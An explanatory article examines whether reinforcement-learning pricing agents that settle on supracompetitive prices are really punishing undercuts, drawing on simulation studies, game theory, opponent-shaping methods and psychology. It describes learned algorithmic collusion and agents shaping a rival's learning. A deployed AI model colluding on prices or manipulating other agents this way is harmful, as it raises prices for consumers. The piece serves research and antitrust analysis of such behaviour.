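# Learned Price-War Punishments in Pricing Agents and Whether They Are Strategic

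## The pricing game, the learning rule and the dispute

A pricing agent is a computer program that sets a firm's prices. Some pricing agents follow rules that a person wrote. Others develop their own through reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, records the reward from each and learns to repeat those that brought the most. Economists have simulated markets in which two learning agents compete, each rewarded only with its own firm's profit. The agents usually settle on supracompetitive prices, which are higher than ordinary competition between the two firms would produce, even though they exchange no messages and nobody instructs them to cooperate.

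If a researcher then makes one agent undercut the other for a single period, a short price war follows. The rival also cuts its price, and both prices climb back to about where they were over the next few periods. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, made this pattern famous and read it as punishment. In their view, each agent has learned a strategy that keeps prices high by making undercutting costly.

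Other economists accept the prices and the pattern but dispute that the answering price cut deters anything. *Artificial Collusion* (den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel, 2022) showed that strategies that are not collusive can generate the same price path, and traced a substantial part of the high prices to agents that had not learned any collusive equilibrium. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence* (Lopes de Moraes and De Losso, 2026) reproduced the price war on 1,024 trained pairs and concluded that it is how two fixed pricing rules return to their resting point after any disturbance.

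### The simulated market

Most of the argument concerns one simulated market, which Calvano and colleagues specified and later researchers copied. Two firms sell similar but not identical products. In every period both set a price at the same moment, and customers then divide themselves between firm 1, firm 2 and buying nothing. A standard formula, logit demand, gives the quantity that firm 1 sells:

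q₁ = exp((a − p₁)/μ) / ( exp((a − p₁)/μ) + exp((a − p₂)/μ) + exp(a₀/μ) )

Here exp(x) is e raised to the power x, and p₁ and p₂ are the two prices. The quality of each product, a, is 2, and the appeal of buying nothing, a₀, is 0. The parameter μ, set at 0.25, measures how different the products seem to customers; the smaller μ is, the more readily customers switch to the cheaper product. Each unit costs 1 to make, so firm 1's profit for the period is (p₁ − 1) × q₁.

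At the Nash price, about 1.473, neither firm can increase its profit in a single round by changing only its own price. Den Boer and colleagues put each firm's profit there at 0.2229. The monopoly price, about 1.925, maximizes the firms' joint profit, and each firm earns 0.3375, which is 51 percent more. Customers are worse off at the monopoly price, and by the demand formula, the share who buy nothing rises from about 6 percent to about 27 percent.

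Each agent chooses from 15 equally spaced prices, ranging from 1.43, slightly below the Nash price, to 1.97, slightly above the monopoly price. Its choice can depend only on the two prices charged in the previous period. There are therefore 15 × 15 = 225 possible states, and a strategy assigns one price to each state.

### How the agents learn

The agents learn by Q-learning. Each agent keeps a table with a row for each of the 225 states and a column for each of the 15 prices, which makes 3,375 entries. Each entry, or Q-value, estimates the total discounted profit the agent will earn if it sets that price in that state and the price with the highest Q-value from then on. The discount factor, δ, is 0.95, so profit one period ahead has a weight of 0.95 and profit ten periods ahead has a weight of about 0.60. A steady profit of 0.32 per period has a discounted total of 0.32/(1 − 0.95) = 6.4.

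In each period the agent finds the row for last period's prices and normally sets the price with the highest Q-value in that row. It then receives its profit, and the two new prices determine the next row. Finally it revises a single entry, the one for the state it was in and the price it set:

new value = (1 − α) × old value + α × (profit + δ × highest Q-value in the next row)

The learning rate α sets how much one experience changes the estimate. Calvano and colleagues used 0.15 in their main experiment, so each update gives the old estimate 85 percent of the weight.

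In an invented example, both firms charged 1.78 last period, and one agent now cuts to 1.66 while its rival stays at 1.78. Under the demand formula, the cut raises that agent's profit for the period from 0.32 to about 0.35. The agent's table holds 6.30 for this cut, and the best entry in the next row is 6.20. The revised value is 0.85 × 6.30 + 0.15 × (0.35 + 0.95 × 6.20), or about 6.29. The cut's estimated value fell despite the higher profit, because the cut led to a row with a low value. That row might be low because the rival has tended to charge little after such a cut. If the rival had usually kept its price up instead, the best entry there might be 6.40. The bracket would then equal 6.43, and enough repetitions would raise the cut's estimated value above 6.40, the value of staying at 1.78.

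A rival's retaliation therefore appears in the table only as a lower number in a later row. The agent has no demand formula and no representation of the rival's strategy or aims.

An agent that always set the best-looking price would never learn about the others, so the designers add exploration. With probability ε, the agent ignores its table and picks one of the 15 prices at random. This probability starts at 1 and falls towards zero according to ε = exp(−βt), where t counts periods. In the main experiment β is 0.000004, so about 37 percent of choices are random after 250,000 periods and about 2 percent after a million. An agent visits each table entry about 20 times on average through random choices alone. Calvano and colleagues set the starting entries to the profit an agent would earn against a rival that prices at random, but these values have almost no weight left by then.

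Learning stops when the preferred price in each of the 225 states has stayed the same for 100,000 consecutive periods. This takes from about 400,000 to several million periods, depending on the amount of exploration. Researchers can then switch off learning and exploration and study the frozen policies, which are the two finished lists of prices.

Q-learning is mathematically guaranteed to find the best strategy, under certain conditions, when a single agent faces an environment that does not change. Two agents learning at once break that condition, since each is a changing part of the other's environment, so researchers have to check afterwards whether a trained pair has found good strategies. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso stress a further difficulty that arises as exploration fades. Once the pair has settled, it visits only a handful of states. The entries for all the others, including those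 that govern the reply to an undercut, rest on experience the agents gathered earlier, when the rival played differently and more erratically.

### Two scales for high prices

Researchers report how far a pair has risen above competition on a scale from 0 at Nash to 1 at monopoly, but they use two such scales. Calvano and colleagues compute theirs from profits and call it the profit gain:

profit gain = (average profit − Nash profit) / (monopoly profit − Nash profit)

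In their main experiment it averaged 0.85. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso used prices instead of profits and called the result the collusion index. It averaged 0.668 in their study, which corresponds to a price of about 1.775.

These figures differ more than the outcomes behind them. Profit rises steeply just above the Nash price and flattens out near the monopoly price, so a pair that charges the midpoint between the two scores 0.5 on prices but 0.70 on profits. *Auditing Algorithmic Collusion from Strategy Graphs* (Eschenbaum and Meylahn, 2026) reports the 0.70 value and, confusingly, calls the profit measure the "Collusion Index". The grid of allowed prices also shifts the zero point a little, because the exact Nash price is not among the 15. A pair that rounds it up to the next allowed price already shows a profit gain of about 0.12.

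### How a threatened price war can hold prices up

In a single round, each firm has an incentive to undercut a high price. If both firms charge the monopoly price, each earns 0.3375. By the demand formula, a firm that cuts its price to 1.66 raises its own profit to about 0.412 and lowers its rival's to about 0.200. The incentive to undercut disappears only when both prices have fallen to 1.473.

Repetition changes the calculation, because today's cut can affect what the rival charges tomorrow. The simplest strategy that exploits this is the grim trigger: charge the high price until anyone deviates, then charge the Nash price forever. Friedman (1971), in *A Non-cooperative Equilibrium for Supergames*, established that such strategies can sustain outcomes better for both players than one-round competition, provided the players are patient enough. How patient follows from the profits above.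 Keeping to the monopoly price is worth 0.3375/(1 − δ). Undercutting is worth 0.412 once and then 0.223 in every later period, or 0.412 + δ × 0.223/(1 − δ). The first is at least as large as the second when

δ ≥ (0.412 − 0.3375) / (0.412 − 0.223) ≈ 0.39

which agrees with the threshold of about 40 percent that Calvano and colleagues give. At the simulation's 0.95 the comparison is lopsided, roughly 6.75 for keeping the price up against 4.65 for cutting it.

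The punisher must also be willing to carry out its threat, even though a price war hurts both sides. Fudenberg and Maskin (1986), in *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information*, state that punishing must be in the punishers' own interest. Game theorists call a pair of strategies subgame perfect when neither player could gain by departing from its strategy in any situation, including the punishment phase. Grim trigger meets this standard because when the rival will charge the Nash price forever, the best reply is to charge it too.

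Grim trigger is fragile in practice because one accidental deviation ends cooperation for good. Agents that explore at random deviate by accident constantly, and Calvano and colleagues give this as the reason their agents never learned grim trigger. An alternative is to punish only temporarily. In a stick-and-carrot strategy, which Dilip Abreu analysed in *Extremal equilibria of oligopolistic supergames* (1986), a deviation leads to a brief phase of very low prices (the stick), after which both firms return to the high price (the carrot). The stick may be so harsh that the punisher would prefer to skip it. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Application*, a course chapter on implicit cartels, explains that a firm that skips it restarts the punishment and so postpones its own return to high profits.

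A scheme of this kind needs a memory of only one period. *Developing Competition Law for Collusion by Autonomous Artificial Agents* (Harrington, 2019) describes one for a market with only a high and a low price. Each firm charges the high price if both firms charged the same price last period, and the low price if they charged different prices. After an undercut, both firms therefore charge the low price for one period, and then return to the high price because their prices matched. If the low and high prices are the simulation's Nash and monopoly prices, and any undercut is treated as a low price, undercutting earns a firm an extra 0.074 this period and costs it 0.95 × 0.115, or about 0.109, the next, so one period of competitive pricing is enough to make it unprofitable.

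Eschenbaum and Meylahn draw strategies of this type as graphs, with an arrow from each pair of prices to the pair that follows it. They allow three prices: Nash, monopoly and the midpoint. In their competitive example, every arrow leads straight to the Nash pair. In their collusive examples, nearly every arrow leads to the Nash pair and a single arrow leads from there back up to the high price, so the firms can return to the high price only by going through the punishment. Even this small game has 101 equilibria across the range of discount factors. Play settles mainly at the Nash price in 28 of them, at the midpoint in 48 and at the monopoly price in 25. Theory can show which outcomes patient firms could sustain, but not which of them two learning programs will reach, or whether they will reach an equilibrium at all.

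### Why economists made retaliation the test

Harrington's definition of collusion builds on this theory. Firms collude when they use strategies that reward a firm for keeping to the supracompetitive outcome and punish it for departing from it. High prices alone do not qualify. Firms might lobby a government for a price floor, Harrington notes, and then charge high prices with no collusive arrangement between them. What matters is a causal link from a firm's conduct now to its rivals' conduct later. (In law the term works differently: by Harrington's reading of American antitrust law, collusion in this sense is not unlawful unless the firms reached it by agreement.)

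Calvano and colleagues adopted this definition because earlier simulations had shown that prices can be misleading. In 2008 the computer scientists Ludo Waltman and Uzay Kaymak found that Q-learning firms restricted their output, and so raised prices, even when the programs had no memory and gave no weight to the future. A program without memory cannot respond to a rival's price cut, so the threat of punishment cannot explain those high prices. The programs had probably failed to find the more profitable move. *Algorithmic collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2023) later called such cases "spurious" collusion and reserved "genuine" for learned strategies that are in fact collusive.

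The distinction matters in practice. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing and Collusion*, a summary for general readers, Calvano and Calzolari describe the sceptics' view that overpricing caused by poor learning should presumably fade as the technology improves. The same can't be expected of high prices that rest on competent strategies, because a better optimiser would gain nothing by changing them.

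Retaliation looked like the observable difference between an agent that has simply overlooked the gain from undercutting and one that has learned a reward-punishment scheme. Only the second must respond when its rival undercuts, and its response must cost the rival more than the cut brought in. A researcher can measure both conditions in a simulation by forcing the cut and adding up the profits that follow.

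The later dispute grew out of a gap in this inference. Agents with a reward-punishment scheme would answer a rival's price cut with their own, but agents can also do this without such a scheme. When two frozen policies play each other, each pair of prices leads to exactly one next pair. With only 225 pairs, prices must eventually settle on one pair or repeat a cycle, whether or not the policies discipline a rival. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso therefore require more than this pattern of responses. The response must enforce a particular path and leave the rival with no profitable deviation from it, including deviations more elaborate than a one-period cut.

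Harrington also writes that a firm in a human cartel resists undercutting because it recognises that its own low price today would bring low prices from its rivals tomorrow. Price data do not capture this recognition. For software, he says only that the program "implicitly anticipates" the response. In a Q-learning agent, any such anticipation must be in the 3,375 numbers in its table.

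## What would make retaliation instrumental

A price war involves two agents, and each of them does something that may or may not count as anticipating the other.

### Restraint and retaliation

Suppose two agents have settled at a price of 1.78, and agent 1 could earn more this period by cutting to 1.66. Agent 1 shows restraint if it keeps its price up because agent 2 would respond with a cut. If agent 1 does cut and agent 2 then drops to 1.54, agent 2 has retaliated. Economists often discuss both behaviors as punishment, but explaining one does not explain the other.

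Calvano and colleagues asked mainly why agents refrain from cutting prices. The forced-deviation test helps answer that by measuring how much profit the deviator loses to retaliation, but it does not explain why agent 2 retaliates. Agent 2 lowers its price after agent 1 has already cut, so it cannot prevent that cut. If agent 2's response is instrumental, it must affect what happens next. It might deter agent 1 from cutting again, but it might instead protect agent 2's sales while agent 1's price is still low, or bring both prices back up sooner.

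Even a textbook punishment can work without the punisher intending to teach its rival anything. Suppose two agents follow Harrington's two-price scheme, with the Nash price as the low price and the monopoly price as the high one. By the demand formula, if agent 2 refused to join the one-period price war, it would earn about 0.118 in that period instead of 0.223. The new mismatch in prices would also postpone the return to high prices, so agent 2 has good reason to retaliate on both counts.

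### Five claims of rising strength

Someone who says that pricing agents punish each other could mean any of five things.

The weakest property is responsiveness, which means that an agent's price depends on what its rival charged before. For example, agent 2 charges 1.78 if its rival charged 1.78 last period, and 1.54 if its rival charged 1.66. A researcher can test for this by holding agent 2's own last price fixed, varying the rival's, and checking whether agent 2's next price changes. Observing the market without intervening may not reveal responsiveness. *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* (2026) describes pairs of language-model agents that charged twice their cost in nearly every period. Some pairs would have responded to a price cut and others would not, but their prices and profits matched, and the rival's previous price varied too little for a regression to detect the difference.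 The pairs could be distinguished only by forcing an agent to deviate. Responsiveness is also easy to produce, since two agents that set prices from tables of random numbers would show it.

A stronger claim is that the response deters the deviation by making it unprofitable. Agent 1's cut to 1.66 earns an extra 0.03 now, but the price war costs it more than that in discounted profit. The forced-deviation test checks for this, and agents that respond to a cut can still fail it. In *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026), about 20 percent of the simulations in which a forced cut was profitable still showed a reward-punishment pattern. The pattern was too weak to deter the cut, and further learning did not strengthen it.

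The deterrent effect does not require responsiveness. *Algorithmic Collusion Detection* (2021) found that algorithms can learn reward-punishment schemes that ignore the rival's actions, and that "self-punishment" then keeps prices high. More importantly, neither responsiveness nor deterrence shows how the behaviour arose, since a rule written by a programmer or reached by luck could have both.

An agent has learned sensitivity if its learned values reflect the rival's later replies and would change if those replies changed. To test this for agent 1's high price, a researcher could replace agent 2 with a program that always charges 1.78 and let agent 1 keep learning. If agent 1 had kept its price up because of retaliation, it should eventually begin to undercut. To test retaliation, the researcher would change what follows agent 2's price cut, for instance by making agent 1 return to 1.78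 at once whether or not agent 2 retaliates, and see whether agent 2 still learns to retaliate. Calvano and colleagues write that a deviating agent is "anticipating the punishment", because it lowers its own price as soon as it regains control, when the rival's last price was still high. Either learned sensitivity or a badly trained row in the agent's table of values would be enough to explain this.

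An agent models its rival if it uses a representation of how the rival will behave when choosing its own price. For example, it might store the prediction that cutting its price to 1.66 will lead the rival to cut to 1.54, compare the profits from cutting and not cutting, and keep its price up. A researcher can test for modelling by altering the stored prediction without letting the agent experience any new profits. If the agent is modelling its rival, the next price it sets should change.

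The strongest claim is shaping, in which the agent acts to change what its rival learns. Agent 2 might hold its price down for a thousand periods, at a loss, to lower the values agent 1 attaches to undercutting. The test is to pair agent 2 with a copy of agent 1 that follows the same pricing rule but no longer learns. If agent 2 is shaping and can find out that the copy does not learn, it should stop pricing at a loss.

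### What a Q-value includes and leaves out

The update rule shows how far a Q-learning agent can get along this scale. When agent 1 cuts to 1.66 against a rival at 1.78 and revises the entry for that cut, agent 2 has not yet answered. In the next period agent 2 charges 1.54, agent 1 earns little, and an entry in the next row falls. The damage reaches the entry for the cut only when agent 1 makes the same cut again. After enough repetitions, against a rival whose rule stays the same, the entry approaches

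Q(cut) ≈ π₀ + δπ₁ + δ²π₂ + …

where π₀ is the profit in the period of the cut and π₁, π₂ and so on are the profits in later periods. The rival's replies affect every term after the first, so a Q-value can support learned sensitivity.

It can do so only if the agent keeps trying the cut. In the earlier invented example, a rival that kept its price up could raise the value of the cut from 6.30 to above 6.40, the value of keeping the price at 1.78. This takes ten updates once the next row reflects the rival's higher prices. The updates never happen if exploration is off. With exploration at 2 percent and 15 prices to choose from, the agent tries that cut about once in 750 periods, so ten updates take roughly 7,500 periods.

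The sum above leaves out agent 2's learning. Agent 1's cut also changes agent 2's profit, so agent 2 revises its table and may charge a different price when the same situation recurs. Agent 1's rows record only last period's two prices, not the contents of agent 2's table. If agent 2 becomes more aggressive, agent 1 gradually averages the new replies into its values, but the update has no term that credits the price that caused the change. Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, describe this as a known shortcoming of independent learners, which treat the other agent as a static part of the environment.

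This affects restraint and retaliation differently. Retaliation by agent 2 lowers the value of cutting in agent 1's table, so ordinary Q-learning can produce restraint that depends on retaliation. It has no equally direct way to produce retaliation that depends on its effect on restraint. If agent 2's retaliation eventually teaches agent 1 to stop undercutting, agent 2 profits from the longer spells of high prices. But in agent 2's table, retaliation gets no more credit for this than any other price that leads back to those spells just as quickly. It can get credit only for protecting agent 2's sales and bringing agent 1's price back up.

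Foerster and colleagues built a learning rule, called LOLA, that adds the missing term. *LOQA* (2024), a later paper in the same line, describes the general idea, opponent shaping, as steering the other agent throughout its learning. Suppose a single adjustable number describes each agent's policy, θ₁ for agent 1 and θ₂ for agent 2, and let V₁ and V₂ be their expected discounted rewards. An ordinary learner adjusts θ₁ to raise V₁(θ₁, θ₂), taking θ₂ as given. A LOLA learner adjusts θ₁ to raise

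V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂), where Δθ₂ = η × ∂V₂/∂θ₂

Here Δθ₂ is the learning step that the rival is about to take, and η is the size of that step. Since the step itself depends on θ₁, the LOLA update contains an extra term:

η × (∂V₁/∂θ₂) × (∂²V₂/∂θ₁∂θ₂)

The first of the two derivatives measures how a change in the rival's policy affects agent 1's return. The second, which has no counterpart in Q-learning, measures how much agent 1's policy changes the direction in which the rival learns.

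Foerster and colleagues tried both rules on the repeated prisoner's dilemma, which has the same structure as a market with only a high and a low price. Each player loses 1 if both cooperate and 2 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector loses nothing and the other loses 3. Pairs of ordinary learners ended up defecting, with an average reward of about −2 per round. Pairs of LOLA learners learned tit-for-tat, in which each player copies the other's last move. LOLA assumes that the rival is an ordinary learner, which is false when two LOLA learners meet. *COLA* (2022) calls the resulting behaviour "arrogant", because each agent assumes it can shape the other without having to adapt to being shaped.

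LOLA shows that a self-interested agent can learn to retaliate because of the effect on its rival's learning. But the finished policy is only a short list of responses that a programmer could have written by hand, so examining a frozen tit-for-tat policy would not reveal whether the shaping term helped produce it.

### Goal-directed action and habit

Psychologists face a similar problem with rats that press levers for food. A rat may press because pressing produces food that it wants, or because it has pressed so often in that cage that the sight of the lever triggers the response. *Hierarchical Action Control*, a review of this research, defines an action as goal-directed if it is sensitive to changes in both its causal link to its consequences and the value of those consequences.

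*The nucleus accumbens as a nexus between values and goals* describes a separate experiment for each kind of sensitivity. In the first, the experimenter trains an animal to press a lever for food, then breaks the link between act and outcome by delivering the food whether or not the animal presses. A goal-directed animal presses less. In the second, the experimenter trains an animal to press a lever for one food and pull a chain for another, then devalues one of the foods by letting the animal eat it until it is full. In the usual design, the animal next gets access to the lever and the chain, but neither produces food, so it cannot learn anything new about the rewards. A goal-directed animal favours the action that used to bring the food it still wants. An animal acting from habit carries on as before.

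"Instrumental" has a wider meaning in psychology than in the question about retaliation. Psychologists call behaviour instrumental when an animal has learned it through the rewards that followed, and this includes habits. *Goals and Habits in the Brain* sets two further criteria for goal-directed behaviour: it must reflect knowledge of what the action brings about, and the animal must want that outcome at the moment of choice. Every price that a trained Q-learner sets by its table is instrumental in the psychologists' sense, but this does not show that it retaliates for the effect on its rival's later prices.

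The two experiments would give different results on a Q-learning agent. An agent that was still learning and exploring could pass the first, because once its rival's prices stopped depending on its own, new experience would gradually change its Q-values to reflect that. Devaluation is harder to pass. Suppose the firm's unit cost jumps from 1 to 1.6, so that every sale at the retaliation price of 1.54 loses money. The agent's Q-value for 1.54 is a single total built up from old profits, which does not separate what will happen from what that would be worth. The agent would therefore go on retaliating at 1.54 until enough new losses had changed the table. A program with a model of the market could recalculate at once. The forum post *Goal-directed = Model-based RL?* notes that the psychology chapter of Sutton and Barto's standard textbook compares learning with a model to goal-directed behaviour,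 and learning without one, as in Q-learning, to habit.

A failed devaluation test is weak evidence of habit in animals. Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026) warn in *The evaluation of devaluation* that a goal-directed action will look like a habit if the experimenter has not made the outcome less attractive. Researchers who study pricing agents can avoid this problem by inspecting the table and the rule that uses it.

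### Agency as adaptation

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent as a system that would adapt its policy if its actions had different effects. This definition does not depend on what happens at the moment of choice. One of the paper's examples is a firm that sets its price to maximise profit. If the firm learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price, it would probably charge a different price. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe is not an agent under this definition, because it would not adapt if the pipe were wider.

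A thermostat falls in between. If someone rewired the heater so that it cooled the room, the thermostat would operate as before, but designers who knew about the rewiring would have built it differently. The thermostat is therefore an agent only when considered together with the process that created it. Kenton and colleagues likewise count the training process in reinforcement learning as an agent, but generally not the frozen policy.

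On this definition, the timing of an intervention matters, because agents can adapt only to changes made before they settle on their policies. The forced-deviation test comes afterwards, as do tests that set frozen agents against scripted rivals, so these tests can show only what a policy does in a new situation. A researcher has to retrain the agents under altered conditions, for instance with a lower discount factor, to find out whether the policy would have been different if retaliation had different effects.

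Kenton and colleagues also give a way to tell what a system pursues as a means. In their example, a mouse on an icy floor goes left or right to look for cheese, which is usually on the right. The mouse would change its choice if the ice made it slip the wrong way most of the time. But it would stop adapting to the ice if its position no longer affected whether it got the cheese, so its position matters to it only as a means.

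For retaliation, the rival's later price corresponds to the mouse's position, and profit corresponds to the cheese. A researcher would first train new pairs of agents in a market where agent 2's price cuts affect agent 1's later prices differently, and check whether agent 2's retaliation changes. The researcher would then repeat the comparison in a market where agent 1's later prices don't affect agent 2's profit. If the retaliation changed in the first market but not in the second, then training would have produced agent 2's retaliation because of its effect on agent 1's later prices.

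A negative result would be harder to interpret, because retaliation that failed to adapt might only reflect poor learning. Kenton and colleagues prove their method correct on the assumption that agents play a subgame-perfect equilibrium after every intervention, but Calvano and colleagues found that their algorithms very rarely do. The same assumptions also exclude shaping, in which an agent raises its own reward by using its decision rule to influence another agent's. Kenton and colleagues leave open which agents learn to do this.

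### Can a lookup table act for consequences?

The case against instrumental retaliation can be set out in five steps:

1. An agent acts for the sake of a consequence only if it would act differently were that consequence not going to follow.
2. A frozen pricing agent sets whichever price has the highest stored value in the row for last period's prices.
3. If the rival stopped responding to price cuts, the stored values would stay the same, and so would the frozen agent's price.
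4. Past rewards explain how the agent came to have these values, but they do not make its present choice one that it makes for a consequence.
5. The frozen agent therefore does not retaliate for the effect on its rival.

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso take a similar view. They follow den Boer and colleagues in avoiding talk of threats, on the grounds that algorithms are "neither tempted nor deterred", and instead ask whether each policy is a best response to the other.

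The second and third steps describe how the program works, and nobody disputes them. Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, gives grounds for rejecting the fourth. Butlin holds that a system behaves instrumentally when it produces outputs because they contribute to good performance over a whole episode of interaction, for example by giving access to later rewards. Q-learning can produce this behavior because its updates pass credit for a later reward back to the actions that led to it. An image classifier can't learn this way, since its answer to one picture has no effect on which picture comes next.

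Butlin builds on the philosopher Fred Dretske, who held that behaviour counts as action only if an internal state controls it, and learning gave the state that control partly because it indicates something about the environment. In a pricing agent, the row for "I charged 1.78, my rival charged 1.66" indicates that the rival has undercut. If the agent learned to charge 1.54 in that row because of the profits that followed, then on Butlin's view the retaliation is instrumental, even though the agent does not calculate consequences when it sets the price. *Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality* (2025) likewise argues that intent does not require planning or a causal model of the world.

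Kenton and colleagues suggest a different reply, which accepts that acting for a consequence requires sensitivity to that consequence but locates that sensitivity in the agent and its training process together. They warn against drawing the agent's boundary too narrowly. In a common design, a critic estimates the value of each action and an actor uses those estimates to choose actions. A modeller who treated only the critic as an agent would conclude that the system is not trying to influence its surroundings, although the system as a whole plainly is.

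The disagreement is largely about when the sensitivity must be present. Under the five-step argument, it must be present at the time of choice, when a frozen table has none. Butlin and Kenton et al. accept sensitivity at the time of learning, but disagree with each other about whether the frozen policy then counts as an agent in its own right.

Learning-time sensitivity still has to be shown for each case, because Q-learning can select actions for their later effects but may not have selected retaliation for that reason. After 250,000 periods in the standard simulation, the rival still sets 37 percent of its prices at random, regardless of what the agent did before. An agent might learn to charge 1.54 after an undercut because low prices earn good profits against an erratic rival. Reward would then have shaped the retaliation, but not through its effect on the rival's later prices. *The Reasons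 that Agents Act* (2024) makes a similar distinction, defining the outcomes an agent intentionally causes as those that give it reason to choose its policy. Inspecting the finished policy cannot show whether retaliation was learned for its effect on the rival, because two frozen tables could hold the same price in the same row for different reasons.

### Short-run sacrifice

People often punish others at their own expense, which suggests another sign to look for. *Extortion strategies resist disciplining when higher competitiveness is rewarded with extra gain* reports an experiment in which people played a prisoner's dilemma for 49 rounds, some of them with a €10 bonus at stake. Players who faced an extortionate partner would have earned more by cooperating fully, but many defected, giving up money to resist exploitation. *Outlearning extortioners* adds that in earlier experiments some people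 eventually stopped punishing when they knew that the extortioner was a preprogrammed computer. That would make sense if they had punished to change the other player's behaviour.

Low profit during the price war is a sacrifice only if the agent could have earned more by charging the myopic best response, the price that earns most against the rival's price in that same period. If agent 1 charges 1.54, then by the demand formula agent 2 earns a little under 0.20 by staying at 1.78 and about 0.25 by matching the cut. The best available price, about 1.51, earns barely more than matching. Even the lowest price on the grid, 1.43, earns within 0.01 of the best. Retaliating while the rival's price is still low therefore sacrifices almost no profit, and usually earns more than doing nothing.

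If agent 1 has already returned to 1.78, agent 2 could be sacrificing profit by pricing at 1.43, where it would earn about 0.32, compared with about 0.35 from a more moderate cut. That alone would not prove punishment, because a poorly trained entry could lead to the same price. Punishment also does not require a sacrifice, since the Nash price that grim trigger prescribes is already the punisher's best reply. A costly cut would be better evidence of punishment if agents stopped learning to make it once it had no effect on the rival's later prices.

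## Experiments that force one agent to cut its price

Researchers run the forced-deviation test after training ends. Calvano and colleagues trained 1,000 pairs of agents at their main settings, froze the learned policies, and let each pair play. Then, for a single period, they forced one agent to charge the myopic best response to its rival's settled price. The rival followed its own policy throughout, and the deviating agent returned to its policy in the next period.

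On average, both agents' prices were low in the period after the cut and then climbed. Most of the price wars ended after five to seven periods. In more than 95 percent of cases, the agent forced to cut its price earned less discounted profit than if it had kept its settled price. Calvano and colleagues repeated the test with smaller and larger cuts and nearly always got the same result. In their main results, the lowest share of unprofitable cuts was 88 percent, when both agents had settled at 1.97, the highest allowed price, and one was forced down to 1.66. Forcing the cut for five periods instead of one produced a similar pattern. With three firms in the market, the price wars lasted longer and were generally harsher.

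The typical loss was 3 to 4 percent of discounted profit. An agent in a pair settled at 1.78 has a discounted profit of about 6.4, so a 3 percent loss is 0.19. The best possible cut from 1.78 earns only an extra 0.03, so the price war costs the deviator roughly seven times what the cut brought in.

So retaliation in most of these pairs is punishment, in the sense that it makes a one-period price cut unprofitable. But this test is easier to pass than it looks, because the agent forced to cut its price returns immediately to its old policy, whereas a more capable opponent might follow the cut with a different sequence of prices. Both agents were playing a best response to each other at their settled prices in only about half of the sessions, although the profit they missed was usually small.

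### A price war that falls to the same level every time

Calvano and colleagues found that the size of the forced price cut had only a small and unsystematic effect on the size of the rival's retaliation. From a settled price of 1.78, the rival cut its price by 13 percent on average, to about 1.54, whether the forced price was 1.74 or 1.43. The table below converts some of their average percentage changes into prices. Rounding makes these prices uncertain by about 0.01.

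| Settled price | Forced price | Rival's next price | Deviator's next price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.78 | 1.43 | 1.54 | 1.56 |
| 1.78 | 1.58 | 1.54 | 1.55 |
| 1.78 | 1.74 | 1.54 | 1.55 |
| 1.66 | 1.58 | 1.53 | 1.55 |
| 1.93 | 1.58 | 1.56 | 1.60 |

The price agents had settled on before the cut affects their retaliation almost as little as the size of the cut does. After a forced cut to 1.58, agents that had settled at 1.93 retaliated with nearly the same price as agents that had settled at 1.66.

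This weakens one piece of evidence that Calvano and colleagues offer for genuine collusion. They trained agents with many combinations of learning rate and exploration, and measured the harshness of retaliation by the rival's percentage price cut. Harshness had a correlation of 0.76 with profit gain. But if prices fall to about 1.55 in a price war wherever they start, pairs that had settled on higher prices would make larger percentage cuts. The correlation would appear even if harsh retaliation did nothing to keep prices up.

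The uniform response is consistent with punishment, since Harrington's two-price scheme also responds the same way to every mismatch. It is equally consistent with patchy learning in the rows that agents rarely visit once exploration has faded. If an agent has learned a high price for the settled row and fairly competitive prices nearly everywhere else, any disturbance will send it to the same low range of prices. Calvano and colleagues describe something close to this. Averaged over sessions, their agents' policies are almost flat and prescribe fairly competitive prices. Within a single session, the intensity of retaliation varies "rather capriciously" with the distance from the settled prices.

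### Overshooting and the deviator's own price cut

Calvano and colleagues considered whether the agents were only returning to a resting point, and argued that their response to small cuts makes this unlikely. When one agent is forced to cut its price from 1.78 to 1.74, both agents charge about 1.55 in the next period, well below the forced price, before their prices recover. The researchers write that this overshooting would be hard to explain in a stable system that returns mechanically to rest, but "makes perfect sense as part of a punishment".

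The argument holds for simple, smooth systems. Suppose each agent's distance from the settled price next period equals *a* times its own distance now plus *b* times its rival's distance now. If a researcher pushes one agent 0.04 below the settled price, its distance next period is *a* × 0.04 and its rival's is *b* × 0.04. Prices return to rest from every disturbance only if |*a*| + |*b*| < 1. Both agents must therefore be closer to the settled price than the forced cut was, so overshooting is impossible.

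Lookup tables are not smooth in this way. As *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* points out, Q-learning treats prices as an unordered set. An agent learns what to do after prices of 1.74 and 1.78 separately from what to do after 1.78 and 1.78, so the smallest disturbance can lead to a very different price. If most of the other rows in the table hold prices near 1.55, small cuts will overshoot and large cuts will not, which is the observed pattern. Overshooting rules out a gradual drift back to the settled price, but two fixed tables can overshoot without any punishment.

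After a small forced cut, the deviator cuts its price further on its own. Calvano and colleagues read this as anticipation of the punishment, but an agent that expected no retaliation could also gain by going below 1.74, because the myopic best response to a rival that stays at 1.78 is about 1.61.

The size of the deviator's price cut is somewhat better evidence of anticipation. The best response to a rival at 1.54 is about 1.50, and the deviator's average price of about 1.55 is closer to that than 1.61 would be. But if the rival stayed at 1.78, an agent charging 1.55 would still earn within 0.004 of the maximum profit. Ordinary learning errors could account for a gap that small.

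### What the retaliator gives up

Calvano and colleagues do not calculate whether the rival sacrifices profit by retaliating, but applying the demand formula to their average prices gives a rough estimate. Because both agents set their prices simultaneously, the estimate depends on what the deviator charges during the retaliation, not on its earlier cut.

| Deviator's price during the retaliation | Rival's myopic best response | Rival's profit at that price | Rival's profit at 1.54 | Rival's profit at 1.78 |
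|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.55 (the observed average) | 1.51 | 0.256 | 0.255 | 0.199 |
| 1.74 (if it kept to a small forced cut) | 1.59 | 0.339 | 0.336 | 0.301 |

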